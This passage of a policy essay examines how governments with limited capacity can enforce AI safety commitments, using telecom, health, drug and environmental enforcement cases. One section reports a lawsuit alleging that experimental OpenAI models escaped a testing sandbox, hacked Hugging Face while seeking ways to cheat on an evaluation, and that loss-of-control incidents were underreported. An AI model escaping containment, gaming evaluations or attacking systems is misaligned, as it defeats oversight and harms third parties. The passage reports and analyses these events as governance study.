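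In December 2015 the commission cited the stability of the industry and cut the fine to 780 billion naira, according to Nairametrics' *MTN completes N330 billion SIM infraction fine after 4 years* (2019). In June 2016 the two sides settled for 330 billion, just under a third of the original sum. TechCentral valued the settlement at $1.7 billion at the official exchange rate, but the naira was then worth about half as much on the parallel market. MTN agreed to pay in instalments and list its Nigerian business on the local stock exchange. It also agreed to comply with its licence, which it was already required to do.

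MTN kept to the schedule. MTN Nigeria's *Consolidated and separate financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2019* (2020) show that it had paid 220 billion naira by the end of 2018 and paid the remaining 110 billion in 2019, the year it listed its shares. Even after the reduction, the penalty was severe, at more than twice the company's 2018 profit.

It did much less to clean up SIM registration. In 2019 the commission's auditors still found 9.2 million improperly registered cards across all networks, though that total doesn't show whether MTN had improved. According to the Nigerian Communications Commission's *We've Deactivated All Improperly-registered SIM Cards, Says NCC Boss*, the regulator cut the number to 2.2 million within a week of a minister's order, and later to zero. But in December 2020 the commission was threatening to withdraw operating licences over SIM records,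 according to ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria's NCC threaten telcos with licence withdrawal over SIM cards* (2020).

The commission has treated smaller companies more harshly. In the same quarter as MTN's first SIM fines, it sealed the office of Skannet, an internet provider, for operating on an expired licence and failing to pay what it owed. Closing MTN would have cut off about 62 million customers. MTN had masts, staff and its most profitable subsidiary in Nigeria, so it couldn't leave as easily as a frontier lab could.

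In July 2012, Brazil's telecoms regulator, Anatel, stopped three of the largest mobile operators from selling new lines in the states where each had the worst record. Rezende (2012), Anatel's president, explained that the agency had counted complaints about failed calls and repairs from January 2011 to June 2012. EBC's *Regulator suspends sales by three phone operators* (2012) lists bans on TIM in 18 states and the Federal District, Oi in five states and Claro in three. The bans covered every state but only one operator in each, so people could still buy a line from another operator. Existing customers kept their service.

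To resume sales, each operator had to submit a plan for improving its service in each state and get Anatel's approval. TIM also had to display a notice of the ban in its shops, and the federal court in Brasília left the order in force when the company challenged it (Seção Judiciária do Distrito Federal, 2012). Converge Digest's *Brazil's Telecom Regulator Lifts Ban on New Mobile Sales* (2012) reported on 6 August, two weeks after the ban began, that Anatel had lifted it. Rezende (2012) acknowledged in *Melhorias da Infraestrutura de Rede das Operadoras de Telefonia Móvel* that the approval of the plans was only preliminary, and Anatel then had to check every quarter whether the companies were carrying them out.

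According to *Planos de Melhoria SMP* (2013), complaints per customer to Anatel about mobile networks fell 39 percent at TIM and 14 percent at both Claro and Oi between August 2012 and July 2013, after Anatel had barred the three companies from selling. At Vivo, which it had not barred, they rose 3 percent. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the ban worked. August 2012 came straight after the ban, and news coverage of it may have prompted more people than usual to complain. Companies with very bad records also tend to improve somewhat anyway, while Vivo started with far fewer complaints and had less room to improve.

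Anatel has taken much longer to collect fines. When Oi sought bankruptcy protection in 2016, it owed Anatel billions of reais in fines. In 2020 the federal government agreed to halve a debt of about 14 billion reais and let Oi pay the rest over seven years. Anatel has also accepted investment in place of fines. In 2020 it agreed to exchange about 640 million reais in fines against TIM for commitments that included bringing 4G to several hundred small towns. Such an exchange can do more for customers than a fine still being contested in court, but the regulator has to work out whether the company would have built the network anyway. These are prominent cases and don't show how much Anatel collects on average.

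TIM began losing sales on the first day of the sales ban, so the penalty did not depend on collecting a fine, which is one of the three chances in the expected penalty. The ban also worked even though Anatel had a poor reputation for enforcement. Idec, a Brazilian consumer group, complained at the time that Anatel had failed to make many of the improvements federal auditors demanded in 2005 and 2006.

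An AI regulator could copy the ban by stopping a lab from taking new subscribers until it filed an overdue audit. A trigger based on users' complaints would be harder to copy, since complaints wouldn't reveal that a lab had skipped a safety test.

### Closing clinics and banning drug importers

A randomised trial in Kenya offers much stronger evidence that inspectors who can close a business improve safety. For *Randomized Regulation* (2022), Bedoya, Das and Dolinger worked with the government on a new inspection system for clinics and hospitals. They grouped all 1,348 health facilities in three counties into 273 local markets and randomly assigned 186 of the markets to the new system, which inspectors applied for 13 months from November 2016. The other 87 kept the old system, under which inspectors had visited about 4 percent of facilities a year.

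The inspectors used a checklist of 471 items, such as clean water, waste disposal and sterile supplies. The total score, as a percentage of the maximum, determined what happened next:

- Inspectors recommended immediate closure for a facility that scored 10 percent or less or had no valid licence.
- A score of 11 to 40 percent gave the facility three months to improve, and a score of 41 to 60 percent gave it six. The rules called for closure if it had not reached a higher band by the third inspection.
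- A facility that scored above 60 percent faced no risk of closure, and inspectors returned after one or two years.

Three to eight months after the inspections ended, facilities in the inspected markets scored 5.2 percentage points higher than those in the other markets, which averaged 35.5 percent. The gain was 6.3 points for private facilities and 2.8 for public ones. Facilities improved their buildings, equipment and costlier supplies more than their written procedures, so the gain did not come only from producing documents for the inspectors. Patients made about as many visits as before, and the average patient paid no more. In half of the inspected markets, inspectors also posted each facility's grade on the wall, which made no measurable difference.

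Enforcement was patchy. The government was supposed to close every unlicensed private facility but closed only 45 percent of them, and many of those reopened, mostly without a licence. Closing a facility took an average of 70 days instead of the planned one day. Only 6 percent of facilities went through all three inspections. Even so, 87 percent of the gain in the safety score for the average patient came from existing facilities improving, and only 5 percent from bad ones closing.

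The threat of closure can't fully explain the improvement, because the best facilities, which were in the least danger, improved at least as much as the others. Bedoya and colleagues suspect that these facilities were trying to stay ahead of their competitors, but the trial was not designed to test this. It also didn't measure infections or deaths, so the benefit to patients' health is inferred from the checklist.

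The trial is still encouraging for a state with few inspectors. An average of six at a time covered about 900 facilities, at roughly $500 per facility. Most closures were for a missing licence, which a clerk can check. However, the inspectors had a checklist based on well-established international standards and years of preparation. An AI regulator has nothing comparable for deciding whether a lab's safety tests are adequate, and may not be able to enter the lab. Closing a bad clinic also did relatively little harm in these counties because 98 percent of patients used markets with a public facility.

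Nigeria's medicines regulator, NAFDAC, has used bans against companies that were harder for it to inspect. FDAnews' *Nigeria Blacklists 12 Asian Counterfeit Drug Producer Firms* reports that the agency accused a dozen foreign companies of dumping fake medicines and forbade Nigerian importers to buy from them. NAFDAC could enforce the ban on the importers even though it had no direct control over the factories. It has also punished importers directly, blacklisting more than 200 from 2001 onwards, according to FDAnews' *Nigerian Pharmacists to Fight Drug Import Ban*.

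It is unclear whether these bans improved the medicines people bought. Critics at the time thought the ban on the dozen companies would be hard to enforce, according to FDAnews' *Nigerian Counterfeit Drug Clampdown Criticised*. Others feared shortages, since local manufacturers supplied only about 20 percent of the market. Official estimates vary too much to show a trend. In 2022 one government agency said that about 70 percent of medicines in Nigeria were fake or substandard, while NAFDAC put the share at 13 to 15 percent, as Think Global Health's *Nigeria's Counterfeit Drug Epidemic* reports. Laboratory surveys don't settle the matter either, because several used a simple test that misses some bad medicines and others included few Nigerian samples, according to Gabel et al. in *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra Nigeria*.

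A regulator cannot revoke a licence that a company never held. In a later case, NAFDAC blacklisted an Indian company, Aveo Pharmaceuticals, over dangerous opioids sold as street drugs, but the agency had never registered any of the company's products, according to The Frontier's *NAFDAC blacklists popular pharmacy over importation of unregistered drugs*. If a developer never applied for an AI licence, the government would likewise have to act against whoever brought its product into the country.

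### How Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok

Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed the next day. They were the first countries to do so (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). Users of X, the social network owned by xAI, had been getting Grok to produce sexually explicit images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia's communications minister said the block was meant "to protect women, children, and the public" (Nusca, 2026, *Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily restrict Grok*).

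The images were evidence enough, so neither government had to examine the model. Both could also order local internet providers to cut off access without xAI's cooperation.

In *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*, Berry (2026) judges that the company had done little about the images before the blocks. Afterwards it negotiated, telling the Philippines, which had also blocked Grok, that it would adapt the chatbot to the local market and exclude pornographic content entirely, according to The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*. Malaysia restored access after about two weeks in return for extra "preventive and security measures", and its regulator warned that it would watch closely.

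Indonesia's terms were more formal. X Corp, which runs X, gave a written commitment with concrete steps to prevent misuse, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). The ministry said it would keep evaluating Grok and could suspend it again. *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (Carmona, 2026) adds that the company guaranteed to comply with national law. Indonesia probably restored access on 1 February, the date given in reports that quote the ministry, although ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) dates it to late January.

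The deal with Indonesia resembles a licence condition. A company that had no licence made a specific promise in exchange for access, and the government named the penalty for breaking it. However, there seems to be no public account of whether the safeguards worked or whether either government tested them. It is also hard to tell how much the blocks contributed to the company's change of course, because regulators in Europe and elsewhere in Asia were condemning the images at the same time, and the EU opened an investigation in late January. Two countries that provide little of a lab's revenue might have got much less on their own.

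### Workarounds, harm to users and political abuse

Users got around the Grok blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia from the start. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* explains that the two governments relied on the domain name system, the internet's address book. Internet providers stopped giving out Grok's address, so users looked it up through a foreign service or used a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

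A block that some users can get around can still cost the company money. Someone who wants a forbidden image will take the trouble to get around the block, but a bank is unlikely to run its customer service through a workaround. A government could increase the loss by telling local payment firms not to process subscriptions to the service. Blocking is therefore better at putting pressure on a company than at keeping a dangerous ability away from people who want it.

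Blocking is even less effective against a model that anyone can download. Once its weights are public, people can run copies on their own computers, and the developer can't recall them. A licence could require safety tests before a developer publishes the weights, but only the country where the developer operates could realistically enforce that. Strict rules for online services might also push some users towards downloaded models, which no company monitors for misuse.

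Much of the harm from blocking a service falls on its users. Students, translators and small businesses lose a tool they depend on, although they had no part in the breach. Brazil's ban on new sales avoided most of this harm. A similar order against an AI service could leave existing accounts alone, or disable only the feature that caused the problem, such as editing photographs of real people. If a hospital or a ministry relies on the service, the licence should give it time to switch.

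The power to block is also easy to abuse. In June 2021 Nigeria's government suspended Twitter two days after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. It lifted the block seven months later, after saying Twitter had agreed to open a local office and pay tax. MTN came under similar pressure over money. In 2018, while the company was still paying off the SIM fine, Nigeria's attorney general demanded a further $1.3 billion and 242 billion naira that he said it owed the state. He withdrew the demand in January 2020 and referred the matter to the tax and customs authorities.

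A licensing law, like a purchasing law, can reduce the risk of abuse by fixing the grounds for a penalty in advance. It should also let the company challenge a block in court within days. A West African regional court ruled the Twitter block unlawful in July 2022, six months after it had ended, which suggests that a block should expire automatically after a few weeks unless a judge extends it.

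## Turning a promise into a legal liability

A licence binds a company only after the government passes a licensing law and the company applies. Courts can often act sooner, because nearly every country already has laws against deception, carelessness and breach of contract. A liability trigger can use one of these laws or a new statute.

Suing also lets a state hire experts for each case instead of employing a permanent staff. Each side brings its own specialists, and a judge chooses between their accounts. The judge may understand AI no better than the regulator did, but how much that matters depends on the legal route.

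### Five routes to court

| Route | Who can sue | What they have to prove | Technical judgement left to the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer deception | Consumer agencies and prosecutors, and in some places customers who lost money | A statement was likely to mislead ordinary people about something that mattered to them | Often little: compare the statement with the company's records |
| Negligence | People the company harmed | The company owed them care, took too little, and so caused their loss | A great deal: what a careful developer would have done, and whether it would have prevented the harm |
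| Contract | The other party to the agreement | The promise was part of the agreement and the company broke it | Depends on how precise the clause is |
| Securities disclosure | Investors and the market regulator | A misleading statement mattered to investors and, for many claims, the company knew or was reckless | Usually moderate: what the company knew about its risks |
| Framework statute | Usually only a public authority | The company did not publish its safety framework, or did not follow it | Moderate: what the framework required and what the company did |

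Deception law best suits a regulator without engineers. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then making it public. Facebook settled without a fine but accepted an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that order. The commission had turned Facebook's own promises into a legal duty, but the penalty came only after eight years and a second violation.

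The promise has to be specific. Courts tend to dismiss a line such as "safety is at the heart of what we do" as puffery, or sales talk that no sensible person relies on. The statement must also have been misleading when the company made it or while it kept repeating it. A lab that honestly promises to run a test, then changes its mind and announces the change, may not have deceived anyone even though it broke its promise.

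In a negligence case, the promise is evidence of what reasonable care requires. A company isn't automatically negligent if it breaks its own safety policy, but the policy makes it hard to argue that the precaution was unheard of or impossible. The evidence is stronger if several rivals made the same promise. In a 1932 American case, a court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios even though most tugs didn't carry them, so a company can't excuse itself by showing that its competitors were just as careless.

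A related claim, negligent undertaking, fits a broken promise more closely. Someone who takes on the job of protecting others may have to do it carefully, even if no law required them to take it on. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes this claim alongside product liability and ordinary negligence. All of these claims require harm, so a lab that skips a test owes nothing under them if no harm results.

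A public promise is rarely a contract, because nobody gave the company anything in return. A government can make such a promise binding when the company needs something from it. OpenAI needed California's consent to restructure in 2025, and *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists prioritising safety among the concessions the state secured. The agreement is binding and requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report summarised in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026). A smaller state negotiating over land or electricity for a data centre could ask for similar terms.

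Securities law can reach safety promises made in countries where enforcement is weak. In January 2019 a dam belonging to the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed at Brumadinho and killed 270 people. Vale's shares also traded in New York, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused it of misleading investors about the safety of its dams. Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle the case. But the commission was protecting investors, not the families of the dead. Securities law is also harder to use against a privately held AI developer, which makes fewer public disclosures to challenge.

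### Statutes that bind companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53 makes the promise itself enforceable. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A developer is large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

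Under this law the state has to show only that a company departed from its framework, not that the framework is any good. That takes less expertise than judging safety, but the company can still dispute what its framework requires. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its framework, and therefore the law, by releasing a new coding model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk "high". It replied that the framework was ambiguous and required the safeguards in question only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods. Even if a lawyer interpreted the clause for the regulator, it would take an engineer to determine whether the model had that ability.

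Ziosi notes that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that first passed the legislature allowed fines of up to $10 million, and up to $30 million for repeat violations. Amendments then brought the law closer to California's and cut those limits to $1 million and $3 million.

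The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on companies regardless of what they have promised. It is strictest about general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a framework, report serious incidents, make no materially false safety statements | $1 million per violation |
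| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Duties in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

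The state attorney general enforces each American law, and the European Commission enforces the EU rules.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the European duties. A company that signs can point to the code to show that it complies, while one that declines, as Meta did, has to show it some other way. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. If a developer under scrutiny offers measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may also make the offer binding by formal decision.

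The Act also lets the Commission fine a developer up to the same 3 percent ceiling for documentary triggers: withholding documents, supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model. For a developer with worldwide sales of $30 billion, 3 percent is $900 million. In the earlier example, where skipping safety tests is worth $100 million, a fine of that size deters the company if its chance of paying is more than one in nine. Under SB 53, the state would have to prove more than a hundred separate violations to take away the same gain. The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, so it is too early to know how it will use that power.

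### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment, reached the internet and got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI said the models were looking for information to help them cheat on an evaluation, and found it, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). The models ran as a swarm of agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. About 700 of them attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to California's filing as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

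On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. It doesn't cite SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), that law's reporting duty generally applies when a loss of control leads to injuries or damage, so it may not have covered many of OpenAI's incidents.

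The statements that California calls misleading are fairly specific. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in sandboxes, closed environments secure enough to prevent a breakout. According to the complaint, the company instead broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, identifies one of these policies as the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI adopted that framework voluntarily, but SB 53 now requires the company to follow it.

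OpenAI doesn't dispute the central events. It announced the hack on 21 July and said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. In a report on 26 August, it acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed the controls separating them from the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, so the two companies may have been talking about different customers.

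The state's other claims are unproven. Its complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and that OpenAI's agents also got into foreign government databases holding health information. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, and says the company answered with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

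Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with the attorney general. In August, OpenAI had itself argued that the law should require developers to monitor models during training and testing. No ruling on the state's claims had appeared by early December 2026.

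California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, along with restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty incidents would cost the two defendants $400,000 together, but if the court counted each of a million Californians who had seen a misleading statement, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion. A California appeals court accepted a high count in 2022, when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 violations.

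The deception claim looks stronger than the nuisance claim, at least for a court without technical knowledge. A judge can compare a promise of constant oversight with the date on which OpenAI learned of the attack. The company may answer that its statements were general aims, or concerned other tests. The nuisance claim would require the court to decide whether OpenAI's testing was an unreasonable danger to the public. That depends on what a careful lab does, and experts will disagree. Nuisance cases can also be very slow. Local governments in California sued makers of lead paint in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019.

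Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June over harm to ChatGPT's users. The suit's ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, product liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company put speed and profit ahead of safety while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, as PPC Land (2026) reports, and wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Holding him liable would put some of the penalty on the person who makes the decisions. By November at least eight states were suing the company over its chatbot.

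Private groups can sometimes use the same laws. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, relying heavily on statements by the companies' leaders about the dangers of AI. A private plaintiff under this law can't collect civil penalties and generally has to show that it lost money or property, which may be difficult for a campaign group.

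OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, and California's attorney general has a large legal staff and subpoena power, but he says he can't get the records he needs. A small state on another continent should expect even less access, though it can compare any evidence made public in the California case with what the company told that state's citizens.

### Contaminated cough syrup in The Gambia and Indonesia

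Medicines provide a test case for liability in states with weak regulators. In the second half of 2022, children in The Gambia began dying of kidney failure, and about 70 died in all. The country had no laboratory able to test the syrups the children had taken, so it sent samples abroad. On 5 October the World Health Organization issued a global alert about four syrups made by an Indian company, Maiden Pharmaceuticals. They contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, toxic industrial chemicals that sometimes replace a safe but more expensive solvent in medicines.

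Officials in the Indian state of Haryana stopped production at Maiden's factory that month. But in December, India's government said its own tests of samples from the same batches had found no contamination, and Maiden denied wrongdoing. An investigation involving American government scientists later concluded that the syrups had very probably caused the poisonings. In 2023, about twenty families sued Maiden, the importer and the Gambian authorities in The Gambia's High Court. They seem to have received no compensation from Maiden in the following two years. The factory, its records and its executives were all in India, whose government disputed that the syrups were contaminated.

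Indonesia lost more than 200 children in the same period, but the companies responsible were local. In November 2023 a court sentenced the chief executive of one manufacturer, Afi Farma, and three of its other officials to two years in prison each and fined them 1 billion rupiah, about $63,000. Prosecutors said the company had relied on its supplier's quality certificates instead of testing the ingredient. Police had found that some of what the supplier sold as solvent was almost entirely ethylene glycol.

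The families' own case took until August 2024, when a Jakarta court ordered Afi Farma and a supplier to pay 50 million rupiah for each child who had died and 60 million for each survivor with injuries. It cleared the government agencies. Parents had asked for 3.4 billion rupiah per death, so they won about 1.5 percent of their claim, or a little over $3,000. The total for the twenty-odd families who sued was probably below $100,000, which would do little to deter a careless manufacturer. The prison sentences probably mattered more. In Uzbekistan, where 68 children died from another Indian company's syrup, the court had people within its reach. In 2024 it jailed 23 people, including an executive of the local importer, and awarded each family about $80,000.

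Causation was fairly easy to prove in these cases, because chemists can detect the poison in the bottle and doctors know how it damages the kidneys. It would usually be harder to prove in an AI case. Suppose an AI lab skips a promised test and a criminal later uses its model to attack a hospital. The hospital would have to show that the test would have revealed the model's ability to help with such an attack, that the lab would then have withheld or fixed the model, and that the criminal could not have carried out the attack with another model. The lab could contest each of these claims, and it would hold most of the evidence.

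The Gambia responded by requiring an independent laboratory in India to test medicines before shipment, starting in July 2023. A customs officer could then check for a certificate, so enforcement did not depend on proving a case in court after a child had died.

### Indonesia's unpaid fire judgments

Indonesia has also sued plantation and timber companies over fires on their land, and in these cases its courts often awarded large sums. A 2009 environmental law imposes strict liability for activities that seriously threaten the environment, so the government doesn't have to prove who lit a fire or that the company was careless. Satellite images show where the land burned, and soil scientists estimate the damage.

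In one such case, a court ordered the palm oil company Kallista Alam in 2014 to pay 366 billion rupiah, roughly $30 million, over fires in the Tripa peat swamp in Aceh. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 2015 and refused to review it in 2017. The company then went back to a local court for protection against enforcement, and the government was still trying to collect years after winning. In another case, the government sought about 7.8 trillion rupiah from a pulpwood company, Bumi Mekar Hijau. The government lost at trial and won about 78 billion rupiah on appeal, 1 percent of the claim.

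In early 2019 Greenpeace counted about 18.9 trillion rupiah in unpaid awards, then worth $1.3 billion. Of that, 16.2 trillion came from one illegal logging case and 2.7 trillion from fire cases. Bumi Mekar Hijau had paid its 78 billion, which was less than 3 percent of all fire awards. Officials had to find assets to seize, often in remote districts and through slow local courts. A plantation company may also own little beyond burned land and mortgaged equipment.

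In the earlier formula, strict liability and satellites raised the chances of detection and proof, but the chance of collection stayed close to zero. A company that expects to delay payment for ten years and then settle has little reason to prevent fires, regardless of the judgment.

The cases also depended on very few experts. Bambang Hero Saharjo, a forestry professor, gave evidence for the government in many of them. In 2018, a company that had lost a case sued him for 510 billion rupiah, but later withdrew the suit. Independent AI specialists are scarce too, so a state that plans to rely on expert witnesses should legally protect them from retaliation.

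A country that wins a judgment against a frontier lab with no local assets has to ask a court in the lab's home state to enforce it. American courts will often enforce a foreign award of damages to victims if the trial was fair and the foreign court had authority over the company, but they generally won't enforce a foreign government's fine. For such a country, a law that lets victims claim damages is therefore more useful than one that only lets the regulator impose penalties.

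### Legal protection in exchange for certification

Companies want to avoid lawsuits even where courts are slow, and a government could use that to get better safety practices before anything goes wrong. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. In return, developers that chose to join would be protected from tort claims (suits for damages over harm) when customers misused their models.

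Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that several private bodies should compete instead, each with its own standards and methods. These bodies would examine the whole company rather than individual models, which change almost weekly. The legal protection for certified companies wouldn't cover claims under consumer protection or civil rights law, so California's deception claim could go ahead against a certified company. The protection also wouldn't apply to an incident like the July hack, since no customer had misused anything.

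This arrangement could appeal to a low-capacity state because private bodies would employ the engineers. But the state would still have to decide which bodies deserved authorisation and notice when one became lax. Competition makes this harder because developers would choose their certifier, and the company with the most dangerous model would gain most from legal protection and have the strongest reason to look for a lenient certifier. Industrial plants in Gujarat chose their auditors in much the same way, and the auditors often reported illegal pollution as legal.

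If a certifier is too lenient and fails to prevent harm, the victims still lose the right to claim from the developer. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among certifiers, but any such safeguard depends on the government recognising poor certification, which a low-capacity state can't do. A safer version would treat the certificate as evidence of reasonable care, which victims could rebut by proving that the developer had hidden something or broken its commitments.

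The offer of protection from lawsuits also has little value where developers don't expect those lawsuits to succeed. If certification costs 30, a developer will join when it expects the lawsuits it avoids to cost 40, but not in a country where it expects them to cost 2. A government would need courts that can award and collect damages before the offer could attract developers.

### What compulsory insurance would add

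An insurer, unlike a certifier, loses its own money when it misjudges a developer. It therefore has a reason to ask for audits, charge developers with weak security more and refuse to cover a company that won't answer its questions. Insurance also leaves victims' claims intact and provides a fund to pay them. The policy should make the developer pay part of each loss so that it still has a reason to be careful.

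Shipping shows how a state with few experts can use insurance to hold foreign companies liable. Under an international convention on oil pollution, a ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance or another financial guarantee, and a certificate to prove it. Port officials can check the certificate without inspecting the hull. If oil spills, victims can claim directly from the insurer, and the shipowner is liable even if nobody proves carelessness, usually up to a fixed limit.

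A government could require any lab with many local users to prove that it is insured by a company with assets in the country. Regulators could identify a missing or expired policy from documents alone, and could respond by blocking new subscriptions or imposing a purchasing ban. Victims would still have to prove causation, but they would no longer have to pursue a foreign company for the money. Insurers could also require a lab to keep its published commitments as a condition of cover, as long as the law barred them from using a broken commitment as a reason not to pay victims.

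The largest risks are probably too big for any insurer to cover. Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite, according to the nonprofits' complaint. Insurers also have little history to use in pricing smaller AI losses, and may set premiums that reflect their own uncertainty more than how careful a developer is. A government could start by requiring modest cover for ordinary harms such as data breaches, and raise the amount as claims accumulate. It should also forbid policies from covering fines, because a company that can insure against a penalty has much less reason to fear it.

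## Publishing the names of companies that fall short

A government can publish a company's name without winning a lawsuit, finding assets to seize or being one of its customers. But this hurts the company only if other people react, for example by no longer buying from it, refusing to work for it or complaining to someone with power over it.

### How a published rating can change a company

Somebody first has to measure what companies do and turn the results into a rating that outsiders can understand. Once officials or researchers publish the rating, an audience has to react in a way that harms the company. The company then has to decide that it would lose less by improving than by putting up with the reaction.

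Any of these steps can fail. Raters judging how well AI companies test their models may see only what the companies choose to show them. They may produce a long report that nobody reads, or set a pass mark that treats a company that narrowly missed it the same as one that did no testing. A minister may hold back the ratings to protect a favoured company. Customers may read the ratings and keep buying because the rival product is worse. A company that feels the pressure may hire better writers for its safety report instead of improving its tests.

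Errors weaken a rating just as they weaken a fine. In the earlier example, a company gains $100 million by skipping its tests. Suppose a bad rating would cost it $200 million in lost business. Raters who rely on published documents give a bad rating to 60 percent of companies that skipped their tests, but also to 40 percent of those that ran the tests and published little. Skipping the tests therefore raises the chance of a bad rating by only 20 percentage points. The expected cost is $40 million, so the company still gains $60 million on average. It would gain even more by also publishing a polished report.

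Six groups can make a bad rating expensive:

| Audience | What it can do | When it is likely to act |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Switch to another supplier | The breach affects them and a comparable product exists |
| Investors | Sell their shares or demand a higher return | They expect lost sales, fines or lawsuits |
| Staff | Leave, organise or ask for more pay | The breach endangers them or offends their principles, and they can find other work |
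| Neighbours | Protest, complain or oppose a permit | They live with the harm |
| Lenders | Charge more or refuse a loan | They doubt the company will repay |
| Senior officials | Order an inspection or discipline a lax regulator | The publicity threatens their own position |

These groups also consider how the others will react. *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution* (García López, Sterner and Afsah, 2004) points out that a banker who doesn't mind pollution may still respond to a bad rating, because other people's reactions could hurt the borrower's sales or expose it to lawsuits.

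### Indonesia's colour ratings

Their study covers the first large rating scheme in a developing country. In the mid-1990s, Indonesia's environmental agency, BAPEDAL, had too few resources to police a powerful and fast-growing industrial sector. In June 1995 it launched PROPER, which graded major water polluters by colour. Black meant that a plant had made virtually no effort to control its pollution, and Red meant that it had made some effort but still broke the legal limits. Blue plants met the limits, and Green plants did much better than the law required. Gold was for international excellence, and no plant earned it. The scheme cost about $350 per plant per year.

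The agency first told 187 plants their ratings in private and warned that it would publish the ratings in December. Among the 168 plants that it rated in all four rounds, five of the six Black plants and 26 percent of the Red ones had moved up by December. The number of plants in these two failing colours fell from 109 to 98 in the six months to December, and to 80 by July 1997. Some plants also moved down, including 31 percent of the Blue ones in the first six months.

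Indonesian plants might have become cleaner without the scheme, so García López and colleagues compared plants in the scheme with others that the agency monitored but did not rate. They used monthly readings, from June 1993 to June 1997, of two standard measures of how much oxygen the waste uses up as it breaks down in water, and allowed each industry its own trend. The data for one measure covered 76 rated plants and 56 unrated ones.

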